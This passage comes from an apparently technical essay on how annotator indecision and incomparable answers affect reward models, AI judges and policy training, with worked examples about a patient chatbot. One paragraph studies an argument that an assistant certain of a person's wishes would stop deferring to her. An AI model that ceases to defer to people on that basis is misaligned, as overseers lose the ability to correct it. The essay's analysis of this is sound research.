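A difference of 20% of the total is also the point where A began to win on every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 in the earlier example. At that difference, A's advantage is 1.5 times B's, which is the ratio A needs to win when completeness has a weight of 0.4 and gentleness 0.6. So with two priorities, a conflict threshold and a range of weights can give identical verdicts. An annotator who reports conflict may be facing a vague criterion or incomparable answers, and the report doesn't show which.

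Flanigan and Si describe their notion of conflict as a hybrid of two of McElfresh and colleagues' models, one in which people are indecisive when the options are close in value and one in which they are indecisive when both options have a high value. These two models best explained indecision among people who could flip a coin. Conflict may therefore explain the kidney data better than the strict rule suggested, and fitting the new model to those data would be a good test of this.

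The model also allows for priorities that no single pair can express. An annotator may want the chatbot to be equally frank with men and women. Whether it should send this woman the gentle answer then depends on what it sends to other patients, which the labelling screen doesn't show. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal the strongest of these priorities. An annotator with such a priority might decline to rank A and B even though she has a clear view of how the chatbot should behave.

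In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. Even a single "undecided" option that covered both conflict and indifference helped. This makes sense because an "undecided" response shows that the evidence is weak or nearly balanced, whereas a forced choice might suggest a clear preference. But the simulated people reported indecision in the way the model assumes, and real annotators may not.

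### What the buttons record

The buttons a team offers annotators determine which of these states it can see. For the patient's two answers, the team could offer one or more of the following.

| Option | What an annotator may mean by it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| "Tie" | A and B are equally helpful | She can't choose, or both contain the same mistake |
| "Unsure" | She doesn't know which is more helpful | Whether she lacks a fact, an opinion or a clear criterion |
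| "Cannot compare" | Neither is better and they aren't equal | Whether she thinks the criterion doesn't apply, or found the comparison tiring |
| Mark every reasonable label | It is reasonable to rank A first and reasonable to rank B first | Whether the criterion has two readings or people may have different priorities |

"Tie" is the riskiest of these labels if it is the only alternative to picking a side, because everyone who hesitates has to use it. Annotators who choose it are also asserting that the answers are equal. They assert less by choosing "unsure", so they can use it honestly in more cases, but it covers almost every cause of hesitation. "Cannot compare" is less precise than it sounds, because someone who hasn't read any philosophy may take it to mean that the answers are about different things.

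*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "response set" for all the labels an annotator marks as reasonable. It uses these sets when the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so that a careful person can find more than one rating correct. The earlier workshop paper *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes this indeterminacy to ambiguous instructions and to vague concepts such as "stereotype".

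Response sets suit the view that people may reasonably rank A and B differently. They fit Raz's and Chang's views less well, because on those views the annotator should not mark either ranking or "tie". Without an extra option for this, she will probably mark both rankings, which would make it look as if she thought each was correct.

### How a response set becomes a forced choice

An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, sets out how forced choices arise from response sets. Each person has a stable response set, containing the options she would consistently endorse if she worked carefully. She may make a mistake and report a different set. If the interface then allows only one option, she has to select one from the set she has in mind. In symbols,

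O = F(Eθ)

where θ lists the shares of people with each stable set, E holds the probabilities of reporting one set when the stable set is another, F holds the probabilities of picking each option from a given set, and O lists the shares of forced choices.

Suppose 20% of annotators think only "A is more helpful" is reasonable, 20% think only "B is more helpful" is, and 60% think both judgments are reasonable. The three steps can turn this even balance into the familiar 60–40 split.

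1. One in six of the people who would accept both labels overlooks the case for B. The shares become 30% for A alone, 20% for B alone and 50% for both.
2. The interface makes the 50% pick one label. Perhaps because A is longer, three-fifths of them pick A.
3. A gets 30% + 30% = 60% of the forced choices, and B gets 20% + 20% = 40%.

A reward model trained on these labels would score A above B, even though the number of annotators who think only A's label is reasonable equals the number who think only B's is.

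Guerdan and colleagues show that one can also calculate θ from O, but only with the reverse probabilities, such as the chance that someone who picked A would have accepted both labels. Forced choices alone don't provide these probabilities, but a team could estimate them by collecting both a forced choice and a response set for a sample of pairs. To estimate the errors as well, the team would need careful repeat judgments. The result also assumes that, for a given item, all annotators have the same error rates and the same habits in picking from a set. That seems doubtful if some favour long answers and others favour gentle ones.

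### Choosing the wrong AI judge

Before a team replaces people with an AI judge, it normally checks how often the judge agrees with them. Forced choices can make a poor judge look better than a good one. Suppose that people consider only one ranking reasonable for 40 of 100 pairs and accept either ranking for the other 60. When forced to choose on these 60 open pairs, most people pick the longer answer. Judge 1 ranks the 40 clear pairs correctly and recognises that the other 60 are open, but when forced to choose on those, it always picks the gentler answer. If the gentler answer is never the longer one, Judge 1 agrees with the majority on only 40 pairs. Judge 2 treats the longer answer as the only reasonable choice on every open pair and ranks 30 of the 40 clear pairs correctly. It agrees with the majority on 90 pairs, so the team selects it, although it misjudged all 60 open pairs and 10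 of the clear ones.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual forced-choice checks can select judges that perform as much as 31% worse than those selected with response sets. A team with mostly clear pairs should expect a smaller loss. Guerdan and colleagues also measured performance against response sets, which is reasonable if a team wants to know which ratings people find acceptable, but less so if it wants the judge to pick the same side as most people.

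### Can annotators recognise incomparability?

Kangyu Wang argues against adding an "incomparable" label, on the ground that annotators can't reliably tell incomparability from equality or from their own uncertainty. The objection is hard to dismiss because philosophers still disagree, after decades of work, about whether hard cases are vague, incomparable or on a par, and an annotator with two minutes per pair has little chance of settling the question. The kidney studies also support the objection, since people seem to have used one button for several reasons.

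But annotators don't have to name the cause of their hesitation. They can press a neutral button, such as "I can't rank these", and answer some follow-up questions. The team can then infer the cause from what resolves the hesitation. The following protocol combines checks from the philosophical arguments and labelling studies described earlier, but is untested as a whole.

| Step | Task for the annotator | If this settles the matter |
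|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Judge the same pair later, with the answers in the opposite order | She had probably misread an answer |
| Add facts | Judge it again with more information about the patient | The task was missing a fact |
| Improve | Compare a slightly better A with B, and a slightly better B with A | The answers were nearly equal |
| Sharpen | Rank the pair with a weight of 0.6 on completeness, then with 0.4 | If the ranking reverses, the weights were the obstacle |
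| Ask for a reason | Explain whether the other weight would have been a mistake | A reason from the task makes the weight a clarification |

The order matters because a cause that an early step would catch can distort the results of later steps. For example, an annotator may be unable to rank the improved A against B only because they don't know whether the patient is about to start treatment. The team would then wrongly conclude that the answers can't be equal.

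Suppose an annotator can't rank the frank answer A and the gentle answer B. The team shows her the pair again after at least 20 others, the gap that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. If she now picks A and can point to something in B that she missed, the team keeps the new label. If she picks whichever answer comes first, she may have no settled opinion, and the team should give the label less weight. In this example, she still can't rank them.

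The team then tells the annotator that the patient wrote "What should I expect?" and will see her doctor next week. The annotator still hesitates, but others might now choose B because the doctor can explain the rest. In that case, the team would add this information to the prompt and send the pair out again, since everyone else has been judging without it.

Next, the team makes A+ by adding a good patient helpline to A, and B+ by adding it to B. The annotator confirms that each addition is an improvement. If she then ranks A+ above B and B+ above A, the original answers were nearly equal and "tie" is a fair label. If she ranks B+ above A but also ranks B above A+, then B was probably slightly better from the start, and the team can record a weak preference for it. Improving only A would miss this gap, so the team tests both directions.

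She can rank neither A nor A+ against B, so an exact tie between A and B is unlikely. But A+ differs from A by one line and from B throughout, so she might notice the improvement when comparing A+ with A and miss it when comparing A+ with B. The team can check by making the improvement bigger. If A and B are nearly equal, a slightly larger improvement should be enough for her to prefer A+ to B. In the weighted example, by contrast, A needs more than 1.5 extra points of completeness to beat B at every weight, over five times the original improvement of 0.3.

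The team now gives her two rubrics, one at a time, in random order. She picks A when completeness has a weight of 0.6 and B when it has a weight of 0.4. Her hesitation therefore came from the trade-off. If she had been unable to rank the answers even with a fixed weight, the problem would have been in the scores, perhaps because she couldn't tell how complete A was. If she had picked A under both rubrics, A's lead wouldn't have depended on which of these weights the team chose.

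Finally, the team asks whether either rubric would be a mistake for this patient. She might reply that 0.4 is wrong, because someone who asks what to expect is asking for information. The weight of 0.6 would then be a clarification, and the team could keep A as the label and add her reason to the guidelines. If she says that either weight is fine and the team just has to pick one, the choice was arbitrary. The team should then record that the ranking depends on the weight and store both rankings with their weights.

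After this last result, the cause could still be either a vague criterion or incomparable answers. The team can also ask the annotator whether it is still an open question which answer would help the patient more, but her reply is weak evidence, as with Chang's argument from resolution. So Wang's objection holds for the distinction between vagueness and incomparability, but less so for equality, missing facts and inattention, because the team can use the protocol to identify those through ordinary rankings.

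The follow-ups can also cause the reversals and hesitation they are meant to detect, because an annotator who sees the same pair five times may guess that the team expects her to change her mind or keep hesitating. Mixing the follow-up pairs with ordinary ones would help. The team should also run the protocol on some pairs that annotators ranked confidently. If those rankings reverse between the two rubrics as often as rankings of the declined pairs do, the reversals aren't evidence that the declined pairs are different.

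### Cost and overuse

Running every step takes about nine extra judgments per declined pair: one repeat, one with added facts, four for the improvements (including checks that each is an improvement), two with rubrics and one closing question. If annotators decline 30% of pairs, as in the smaller kidney study, a set of 10,000 pairs needs about 27,000 extra judgments, far more than the original 10,000. Someone also has to write the improved answers and the extra facts.

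A random sample takes much less work. Following up 5% of the declined pairs means 150 pairs and at most 1,350 judgments. At 1.9 minutes per comparison, the time lawyers took in Yang and colleagues' study, 1,350 judgments would take about 43 hours. Without diagnosing every pair, the sample would show whether most of the hesitation comes from missing facts, which the team can fix in the prompt, or from trade-offs, which it can't.

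Annotators may also opt out to avoid effort. If a team pays by the pair, an annotator can earn more by declining every pair that takes work. Asking her a series of follow-up questions each time she declines would discourage this, but it would also teach honest annotators to guess. It is better to pay for time, ask follow-up questions about a random sample of declined pairs, and include some pairs with an obvious winner, such as an accurate answer against one that gives the wrong dose. An annotator who often declines the obvious pairs is probably avoiding work.

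Even careful people probably vary a lot in how often they decline to rank. In the larger kidney survey, 26 of the 132 people who could flip a coin never did so. A team that compares pairs by how often annotators declined to rank them should therefore have the same people judge every pair, or adjust for each person's usual rate of declining. Otherwise a pair may look hard only because it went to annotators who often decline.

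Declining to rank also discards information if the annotator leans toward one answer. The team can reduce this loss by asking annotators who decline which answer they would pick if they had to, and storing the reply in a separate field. The kidney results suggest that many of these replies would agree with the majority. But the replies may also reflect a habit of choosing the longer answer, so the team shouldn't merge them with the labels from people who ranked the pair without hesitation.

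## Preference models for ties, vague weights and incomparable outputs

Once annotators can say that they can't rank a pair, the team needs a preference model that can use that label. The Bradley-Terry model can't use it, because it only predicts which answer annotators will choose, based on the difference between two scores. It can also fail on forced choices, when annotators prefer a slightly improved answer to the original but choose both versions equally often over a very different answer.

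### Votes that no scores can fit

Suppose annotators compare the frank answer A, the gentle answer B and A+, which is A with a helpline number added. They prefer A+ to A 95% of the time, but split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B. An even split requires equal scores, so A and A+ must both have the same score as B. The model then predicts an even split between A+ and A, but a 95% preference requires a score gap of log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.94.

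The trained scores are therefore a compromise between the three comparisons. If each comparison appears equally often in the dataset, the best fit makes the sum of each answer's predicted win rates equal the sum of its observed win rates. With B's score set to zero, this gives two equations.

For B: sigmoid(−r(A)) + sigmoid(−r(A+)) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so r(A) = −r(A+)

For A+: sigmoid(2r(A+)) + sigmoid(r(A+)) = 0.95 + 0.5 = 1.45, so r(A+) ≈ 0.663

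| Comparison | Votes | Best Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 95% | 79% |
| A over B | 50% | 34% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 66% |

The fit is wrong for all three comparisons, and more votes in the same proportions wouldn't change the fit. Policy training can make the error much worse. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, a gap of 0.663 multiplies the odds of writing A+ rather than B by about 750, even though annotators split evenly between the two.

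The model goes wrong because it treats how often annotators agree as a measure of how much better one answer is. Annotators agree that A+ is better than A because adding a helpline number has no drawback, not because it makes the answer much better. They split over A and B because there are strong reasons to prefer each.

A team could detect this with 100 votes on A+ against B. The standard error would be about 5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a predicted 66% from an even split. But the team would first have to write A+ and collect votes on it, because ordinary preference datasets contain few deliberately improved answers.

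### Models with a tie

The two classic extensions of Bradley-Terry add a third outcome. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe both. Rao and Kupper (1967) gave the judge a threshold of perception, below which she can't state a clear preference. Davidson (1970) made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. If δ is A's score minus B's, Davidson's model is:

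P(A wins) = e^(δ/2) / D

P(B wins) = e^(−δ/2) / D

P(tie) = ν / D, where D = e^(δ/2) + e^(−δ/2) + ν

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. According to Drago and colleagues, researchers have used both models to extend DPO so that it can train on tied pairs without the usual loss of performance. This helps when annotators consider two outputs equal.

Modeling ties doesn't help with A and B, because both models still predict every outcome from one difference in scores. Suppose annotators get a tie button, and 80% press it when they compare A or A+ with B, and the rest split evenly. The votes on A+ against A stay at 95 to 5. The best fit of Davidson's model then predicts that only 61% prefer A+ to A and that 38% call them a tie. For A+ against B, it predicts 35% for A+, 4% for B and 61% ties. As before, the fit understates how clearly annotators favor the helpline number and puts B between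 A and A+.

A strict threshold works slightly better. Benavoli and colleagues describe a rule under which a person keeps both options if their scores differ by no more than some limit. If the limit is 1 and the scores are 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 1.2 for A+, then A+ ranks above A, but neither ranks above or below B. This is the pattern the small-improvement test is meant to detect.

A second improvement shows the difference. Suppose A++ is also better than A+ by more than the limit, and annotators still can't rank it against B. A++ is then more than 2 points above A, but two answers that are both within 1 point of B can't be more than 2 points apart. So if a person notices both improvements but can't rank any of the three versions against B, the pattern can't be explained only by trouble noticing small differences. Benavoli and colleagues draw the same distinction in theory, counting a limit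 on what someone can discern as bounded rationality and reserving "proper" incomparability for a person with more than one utility function.

### What forced choices look like from outside

The earlier sections described annotators who change their answers when an interface forces them to rank incomparable options. Benavoli and colleagues give this a formula. Their imagined person has two utilities, and when she has to choose, she combines them with a weight that varies somewhat from one choice to the next. Let c and g be the first answer's leads on completeness and gentleness (negative if it is behind), let t be the average weight on completeness, and let τ measure how much the weight varies. Then, approximately:

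P(first answer wins) = Φ( (t·c + (1 − t)·g) / (τ·|c − g|) )

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The numerator is the ordinary weighted lead of one output over the other. The denominator is noise, which grows when the two criteria favor different outputs. Bradley-Terry instead gives every comparison the same amount of noise.

In the weighted example, A scores 3 higher than B on completeness and 3 lower on gentleness, and A+ is A with 0.3 more completeness. With t at 0.5 and τ at 0.1, the formula predicts that A beats B 50% of the time, A+ beats B 59% of the time, and A+ beats A almost every time. If a few slips lower the last figure to 95%, the results are close to the votes that Bradley-Terry couldn't fit. A careful person with two aims could therefore produce those votes without misjudging either answer.

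Benavoli and colleagues conclude that collecting forced choices makes current alignment practice "flawed from the start". Their argument uses a game in which an assistant can act, do nothing or defer to a person. If the person's choices look noisy and the assistant is certain of what she wants, it gains nothing by deferring, because she might pick the wrong option. Forced choices make a rational person look noisy, so the assistant would stop deferring to her.

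This argument doesn't fully support the conclusion because it requires an assistant that is certain about the person's utilities. In the same model, an uncertain assistant may still do best by deferring. In 1,000 simulations, the version that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, while versions that kept a distribution sometimes did. Forced labels do harm in this model when a developer combines them with a point estimate, which is how most reward models work. Keeping a distribution over scores would therefore address part of the problem even with the same labels.

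### A distribution over scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed distributional preference learning in 2023. The reward model gives each answer a distribution of possible scores, and the predicted chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is the chance that a draw from A's distribution exceeds a draw from B's. They designed the method for hidden context, meaning anything that affects the labels but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator is or which criterion she had in mind.

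They also proved that Bradley-Terry, fitted to labels with hidden context, implicitly ranks answers by their Borda count, which here amounts to their average share of wins. In the first example, A+ wins 72.5% of its comparisons on average, B wins 50% and A wins 27.5%, which explains their order.

With independent normal distributions, the prediction is:

P(A wins) = Φ( (mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B) )

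This can nearly fit the example by giving B a very wide spread. Let A and A+ have means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.43, and let B have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. A+ then beats A 95% of the time, A and B each win half the time, and A+ beats B 54% of the time. The fit implies that people disagree a lot about how good B is and hardly at all about A.

That explanation fails once the team improves B as well. Annotators may agree that B+ is better than B but still split over B+ and A. By the same reasoning, A's spread would then have to be much wider than B's, which contradicts the first explanation, where B's spread had to be wider. No independent normal distributions come close to fitting both sets of votes.

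Correlated scores can fit these preferences. If every answer's score has a standard deviation of 1, A+ averages only 0.1 above A, and the scores of A and A+ have a correlation of 0.998, then A+ beats A 95% of the time but beats B only 53% of the time. The correlation is plausible because an annotator who values frankness will score both A and A+ highly, and one who doesn't will score both low. The same approach works for B and B+.

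The correlated reward models of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues allow this, provided the team also asks annotators for the best of three answers.

A team could turn such a model into a partial ranking by ranking a pair only if the predicted probability is above, say, 90%. In the example, this ranks A+ above A and leaves both unranked against B. The rule is useful, but an unranked pair means only that the model predicts a divided vote. The cause could be two groups of annotators who confidently disagree, careless annotators, a vague criterion or incomparable answers, and the spread of scores doesn't show which.

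Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, offer a cheaper repair that keeps a single score. They had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times and used the votes to set a margin m, which runs from 0 for a five–five split to 1 for a unanimous vote. The loss becomes:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

A unanimous vote pushes the scores further apart than a close one. Three people estimated, for each of 150 test pairs, how many users out of ten would prefer each answer. The correlation between these estimates and the model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs whose prompts allowed several correct answers, and stayed at about 0.80 on the other 44.

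The improvement is modest. The method also treats a split vote as a weak preference, so the loss pushes the recorded winner above the loser even when m is 0. The margins come from an AI judge, and if that judge rarely changes its answer, like the models in the kidney study, many pairs that people disagree about will get a margin close to 1.

### Requiring every weighting to agree

Kangyu Wang proposes a different use of several scores, based on the permissible orderings of Hájek and Rabinowicz. An AI system contains several reward models that weight its objectives slightly differently. If they all favour the same option, the system prefers it. If they all score two options equally, it is indifferent. If they disagree, it treats the choice as hard.

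With weights on completeness from 0.4 to 0.6, the ensemble ranks A+ above A and leaves both unranked against B, so it passes the small-improvement test without any correlation between scores. When the overall score is a weighted sum of two criteria, two models are enough, one at 0.4 and one at 0.6. The gap between two answers' scores changes linearly with the weight, so an answer that scores higher at both ends also scores higher everywhere in between. With more criteria, the team needs one model for each corner of the region of admissible weights.

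Wang contrasts this with robust optimisation, which assumes that one set of weights is correct and guards against not knowing which. A common form picks the option whose worst score is highest. A's worst score is 5.6, at a weight of 0.4, and B's is 5.8, at a weight of 0.6, so this method would choose B. The ensemble gives no ranking, since it isn't based on the assumption that one weight is correct. The same two models and four scores thus lead to different outputs, depending on what the team thinks the weights represent.

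Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual proposal and leaves its feasibility to others. Separately trained reward models will probably disagree for reasons unrelated to weights, such as their random starting values, so a pair could look hard because of chance differences in training. It would be safer to train one network to score completeness and gentleness separately, and then apply the different weights to those scores. Two trained scores will also almost never be exactly equal, so the team would have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie.

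The range of weights matters even more. Adding another weighting to the ensemble can remove rankings but never create one. When A's completeness rises by 1.8, A beats B at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, but the pair would be unranked again if the range started at 0.2. If the team allowed every weight from 0 to 1, an answer could rank above another only if it were at least as good on both criteria and better on one. The answers that no other answer outranks under this rule form what engineers call the Pareto front.

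Wang argues that a Pareto front can't identify hard choices. In his example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be on the front because the cake is better in one respect, yet nobody finds that choice hard. Two options a person considers exactly equal can also both be on the front. A narrow range of weights avoids treating easy choices like the first one as hard, so the ensemble's usefulness depends heavily on how the team sets the range.

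### Learning two scores from choices

An ensemble needs scores for each criterion, but a team may have only overall judgments. Benavoli and colleagues show that a model can learn two hidden utilities if people can keep both options. In their model, people reject an option only if another beats it on both utilities. In a simulated example with 100 choices among 60 options, the method recovered two utility curves that explain the choices.

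One of their own pairs shows the drawback. The first option has utilities of 9.10 and 8.88, and the second has 9.47 and 3.05. The simulated person keeps both because the second is ahead by 0.37 on one utility, even though it is behind by 5.83 on the other. We can't tell from the choices that this trade-off is lopsided, since stretching either utility would leave every choice the same. The method would therefore group a pair in which one answer is barely gentler and far less complete with pairs like A and B.

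Drago and colleagues' model, which they call multi-objective Bradley-Terry, does respond to the size of the gaps. For each pair, an annotator picks one of four outcomes: the first answer is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The model gives each answer one score per criterion and subtracts the second answer's scores from the first's. It then calculates a value for each outcome from these gaps:

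- first better: half the sum of the gaps
- second better: minus half the sum of the gaps
- tie: α
- incomparable: γ × √d × (standard deviation of the gaps) + β

Here d is the number of criteria, α and β measure how readily the annotator reports ties and incomparability in general, and γ measures how strongly she responds to conflict. The probability of an outcome is e raised to its value, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all four outcomes. The standard deviation is large when an answer is far ahead on one criterion and far behind on another. With one criterion and no incomparable outcome, the model reduces to Davidson's. If ties are also removed, it reduces to Bradley-Terry.

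For A against B, the gaps are 3 and −3, so their sum is 0 and √2 times their standard deviation is about 4.24. With α = 0.5, β = −0.5 and γ = 0.5, the four values are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.62. The table gives the resulting probabilities and those for the two comparisons involving A+.

| Comparison (gaps) | First better | Second better | Tie | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B (3, −3) | 11% | 11% | 19% | 58% |
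| A+ against B (3.3, −3) | 12% | 9% | 18% | 61% |
| A+ against A (0.3, 0) | 27% | 20% | 38% | 16% |

The first two rows fit the small-improvement test, because the helpline number leaves A+ and B incomparable. The third row is wrong for our annotators, who nearly all see that A+ is better than A. The model makes a tie the most likely outcome, so it doesn't capture small improvements.

Making every score gap 20 times as large would reduce the problem, because the model would then predict that 75% prefer A+ to A. But it would also predict that practically everyone calls A and B incomparable. With these values of α, β and γ, the model can't describe annotators who reliably notice a small improvement but are only fairly likely to call the harder pair incomparable. Fitted values might do better.

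The model handles lopsided pairs better than a strict Pareto rule, which treats two answers as incomparable whenever each is better on at least one criterion. If one answer leads by 10 on completeness and trails by 0.1 on gentleness, the model predicts an 86% chance that annotators prefer that answer and a 13% chance that they call the two incomparable.

### Why the extra outcome makes learning harder

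Drago and colleagues set three conditions for any model with these four outcomes. The most likely outcome should be a preference for one answer when it is far ahead on every criterion, a tie when the answers are level on every criterion, and incomparability when each answer is far ahead on some criterion. They prove that with two or more criteria, no model can meet these conditions and also have a loss that is convex in the gaps for every outcome.

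A convex loss is bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where training can get stuck. The example shows why this loss is not convex. The gaps (3, −3) and (−3, 3) each make incomparability 58% likely, but halfway between them, at (0, 0), it is only 14% likely. For a pair labelled "incomparable", the loss is therefore about 0.54 at either end and 1.95 in the middle. Training could settle on either side of this hump, and the wrong side may conflict with other labels for the same answers.

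If training finds the best overall fit, the error shrinks as labels accumulate. If it stops at a fit that is only locally best, Drago and colleagues' bound on the error includes an extra term that grows with the share of incomparable labels and doesn't shrink with more data. They give a procedure that finds the best overall fit for two criteria, but finding it for three is an open problem. These results assume that scores are weighted sums of known features. Developers already train neural reward models whose losses are non-convex in their parameters, even with plain Bradley-Terry, so the problem may be smaller in practice than the theorem suggests.

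A more serious limitation is that the labels don't fully determine the separate scores. With enough varied comparisons, they determine the sum of an answer's scores, up to a constant that cancels in every comparison. With two criteria, they also determine the two scores, except for the overall scale of the conflict between them and which score belongs to which criterion. Someone would have to inspect the results to find out whether the first score measures completeness or gentleness.

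With three or more criteria, infinitely many sets of scores fit the labels equally well. Suppose one answer leads another by 3 on completeness, −3 on gentleness and 0 on brevity. Leads of roughly 1.7, 1.7 and −3.5 have the same sum and standard deviation, so the model predicts the same labels. But the answer is less gentle under the first set of scores, and gentler but much less brief under the second. If every answer's scores are rotated in this same way, no number of comparisons can distinguish the rotated scores from the originals.

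If one answer is ahead on every criterion, it seems reasonable to require that a preference for it be more likely than incomparability. Some values of γ meet both this requirement and the other conditions when there are two or three criteria, but none do when there are four or more. This is because the standard deviation measures how unequal the leads are, even if they all point the same way. The model can therefore treat an answer that is far ahead on one criterion and slightly ahead on the rest as a case of conflicting criteria. A rubric with eight factors, like the psychiatrists', would be well over the limit of three.

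The model also treats every "incomparable" label as reflecting a conflict between criteria, although β can absorb a general tendency to choose that label. Drago and colleagues recognise that people may also report incomparability because information is missing or the request is ambiguous, but they set those cases aside. A labelling team would have to remove such cases before using the model, for instance with the follow-up questions described in the previous section.

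Drago and colleagues also don't test the model on human labels. They illustrate it in GridWorld, a simple simulated environment, with two and three objectives. They cite some behavioural evidence for the general approach from an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022). People who could defer a decision chose more consistently than people who had to choose, and a model with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than a model of standard rational choice. That supports offering the fourth label, but it doesn't show that annotators use it as these formulas describe.

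### The case for measuring how much better

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that the missing information is the strength of each preference. They keep a single score per answer and propose to measure that score better.

The paper's main proof uses two hypothetical language models that differ on only two prompts. The first model answers a medical question better, and the second writes better prose on the other prompt. One developer cares more about the medical question, and another cares more about the prose. Both developers would pick the same winner on each prompt, so their labels would be identical even though they want different models. No training method that uses only the labels can give both developers what they want.

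Whitfill and Slocum object to using Bradley-Terry to fill this gap. The model infers the size of a preference from how often people choose each answer, which they consider a poor guide to importance. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and removing dangerous medical advice might both win nearly every vote, and would then get similar scores. The same confusion of agreement with size distorted the scores of A, A+ and B.

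They therefore asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and trained a model so that score differences match the stated amounts w:

loss = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

Five annotators valued over 25,000 pairs and reported that this took 6–10% longer than simply choosing. In the most direct test, annotators compared two simple models that differed on three prompts, and the researchers checked whether training favored the model each annotator preferred. The version of DPO that used the amounts favored that model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, it favored the preferred model 92% of the time, compared with 33% for ordinary DPO.

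The results from training a real chatbot are less impressive. On new pairs, the method using payment data favoured the better answer 51.6% of the time and ordinary DPO 51.1%, both hardly better than chance. When the researchers weighted each pair by the amount annotators would pay, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better on matters of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. These results fit the claim that payment data shift a model's learning towards what matters more, though the effect is small.

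The amounts were also hypothetical, since nobody paid anything. An annotator asked to price a gentler tone may construct a figure on the spot.

Whitfill and Slocum assume completeness, so their proposal doesn't solve the problem with A and B. Suppose an annotator would pay $1 to replace A with A+, but nothing to swap either one for B, or B for either one. If she means that neither answer in these swaps is better, but that they aren't equal either, a payment of zero misreports her view. The best fit to her three amounts values A+ at 33 cents more than B and B at 33 cents more than A. Fitting Bradley-Terry to votes produced the same error for the same reason, because the amounts can't all be differences between single scores.

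Payment data make the inconsistency easier to find. One annotator's three answers are enough, since $1 and two zeros don't add up, whereas with votes a team needs many annotators or repeats to see that the scores don't fit. The team could then ask her for the lowest and highest amount she would consider reasonable. For A against B, the range might include amounts favoring either answer, which would be more informative than zero.

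### Choosing a model

If the team can settle what the criterion means, a single score per answer is enough. Suppose the patient's request shows that completeness deserves a weight of 0.6. A+ then beats A by 0.18 and B by 0.78, and A beats B by 0.6, so all three answers fit on one scale. Any remaining disagreement comes from slips or difficulty judging completeness, and Bradley-Terry with a tie option is a reasonable model of both. Payment data are worth adding if the team needs to know which mistakes matter most across different prompts.

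If nothing about the task favours a weight of 0.6 over 0.4, the team needs a set of scores. It doesn't have to decide first whether the criterion is vague or the answers are incomparable, because both lead to a range of weights and the ensemble treats that range the same way. The distinction matters only if someone later reduces the set to one score. Choosing 0.6 would then make the word more precise if the problem was vagueness, or set a policy on what to send patients if it was incomparability.

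| Diagnosis | Suitable model | Labels it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion now settled | One score, with a tie outcome | Choices and ties | Mistakes agreement for importance |
| People steadily want different things | Distribution of scores, or a model per group | Several labels from each person | The spread doesn't show its cause |
| Weights vague or answers incomparable, criteria known | Separate scores and a range of weights | Scores on each criterion | Someone has to set the range |
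| Answers incomparable, only overall judgments available | Multi-objective Bradley-Terry | Four outcomes | Unclear scores beyond two criteria, no test on people |

Where annotators can score the criteria separately, the method in the third row is probably a better choice than the one in the fourth. Annotators make only judgments they are able to make, such as how complete an answer is, and others can inspect and change the trade-off between criteria. The fourth method is meant to recover the criteria from overall judgments, but its own theorem shows that full recovery is impossible when there are three or more criteria.

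The change may also be fairly small for teams that already use several rubrics. NVIDIA averages per-rubric scores into one reward for its recent Nemotron models. A team with such a system could also compare two answers under several weightings and flag the pairs whose order depends on the weights. It should keep the separate scores in any case, because it can't recover them from the average if it later chooses different weights.

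## What a trained system should output when neither answer ranks higher

A preference model can leave the frank answer A and the gentle answer B unranked, but a chatbot still has to send the patient something. Its developer can have it pick one at random, follow a fixed convention, offer both answers, or ask the patient what she wants. The developer can also train the chatbot so that both kinds of answer stay likely. If the developer doesn't choose a policy, the training process will in effect determine it.

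### What training does by default

Policy training can exaggerate a modest majority, as it did with the 60–40 split. The table shows how often a model trained to the theoretical optimum would write A rather than B if it started out equally likely to write either. A lower β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model.

| Votes for A | Writes A, with β = 1 | Writes A, with β = 0.1 |
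|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% |

If a model writes the frank answer nine times out of ten before training, an exact tie will leave that rate unchanged, although nobody may have chosen it. Deleting the pairs that raters split on doesn't make the model neutral either. It will treat the patient's question like the remaining pairs, and if the more complete answer usually won those, it will probably learn to give the more complete answer here too, which is A.

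With β at 1, the model would write A as often as annotators voted for it, which is one way to keep both kinds of answer likely. But β applies to every pair, including those with a clear winner. If 5% of annotators missed a wrong dose, the model would choose the answer with that dose 5% of the time. It would be safer to fine-tune the finished model on examples of both A and B, in proportions chosen deliberately rather than copied from the votes.

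### The policies compared

Suppose that patients differ in their priorities, with weights on completeness spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. With the earlier scores, a patient with weight w loses 3 − 6w points if she gets A when B would suit her better, and 6w − 3 points in the opposite case. The last column of the table is for patients whose priorities differ much more.

| Policy | Average loss, weights from 0.4 to 0.6 | Average loss, weights from 0 to 1 |
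|---|---|---|
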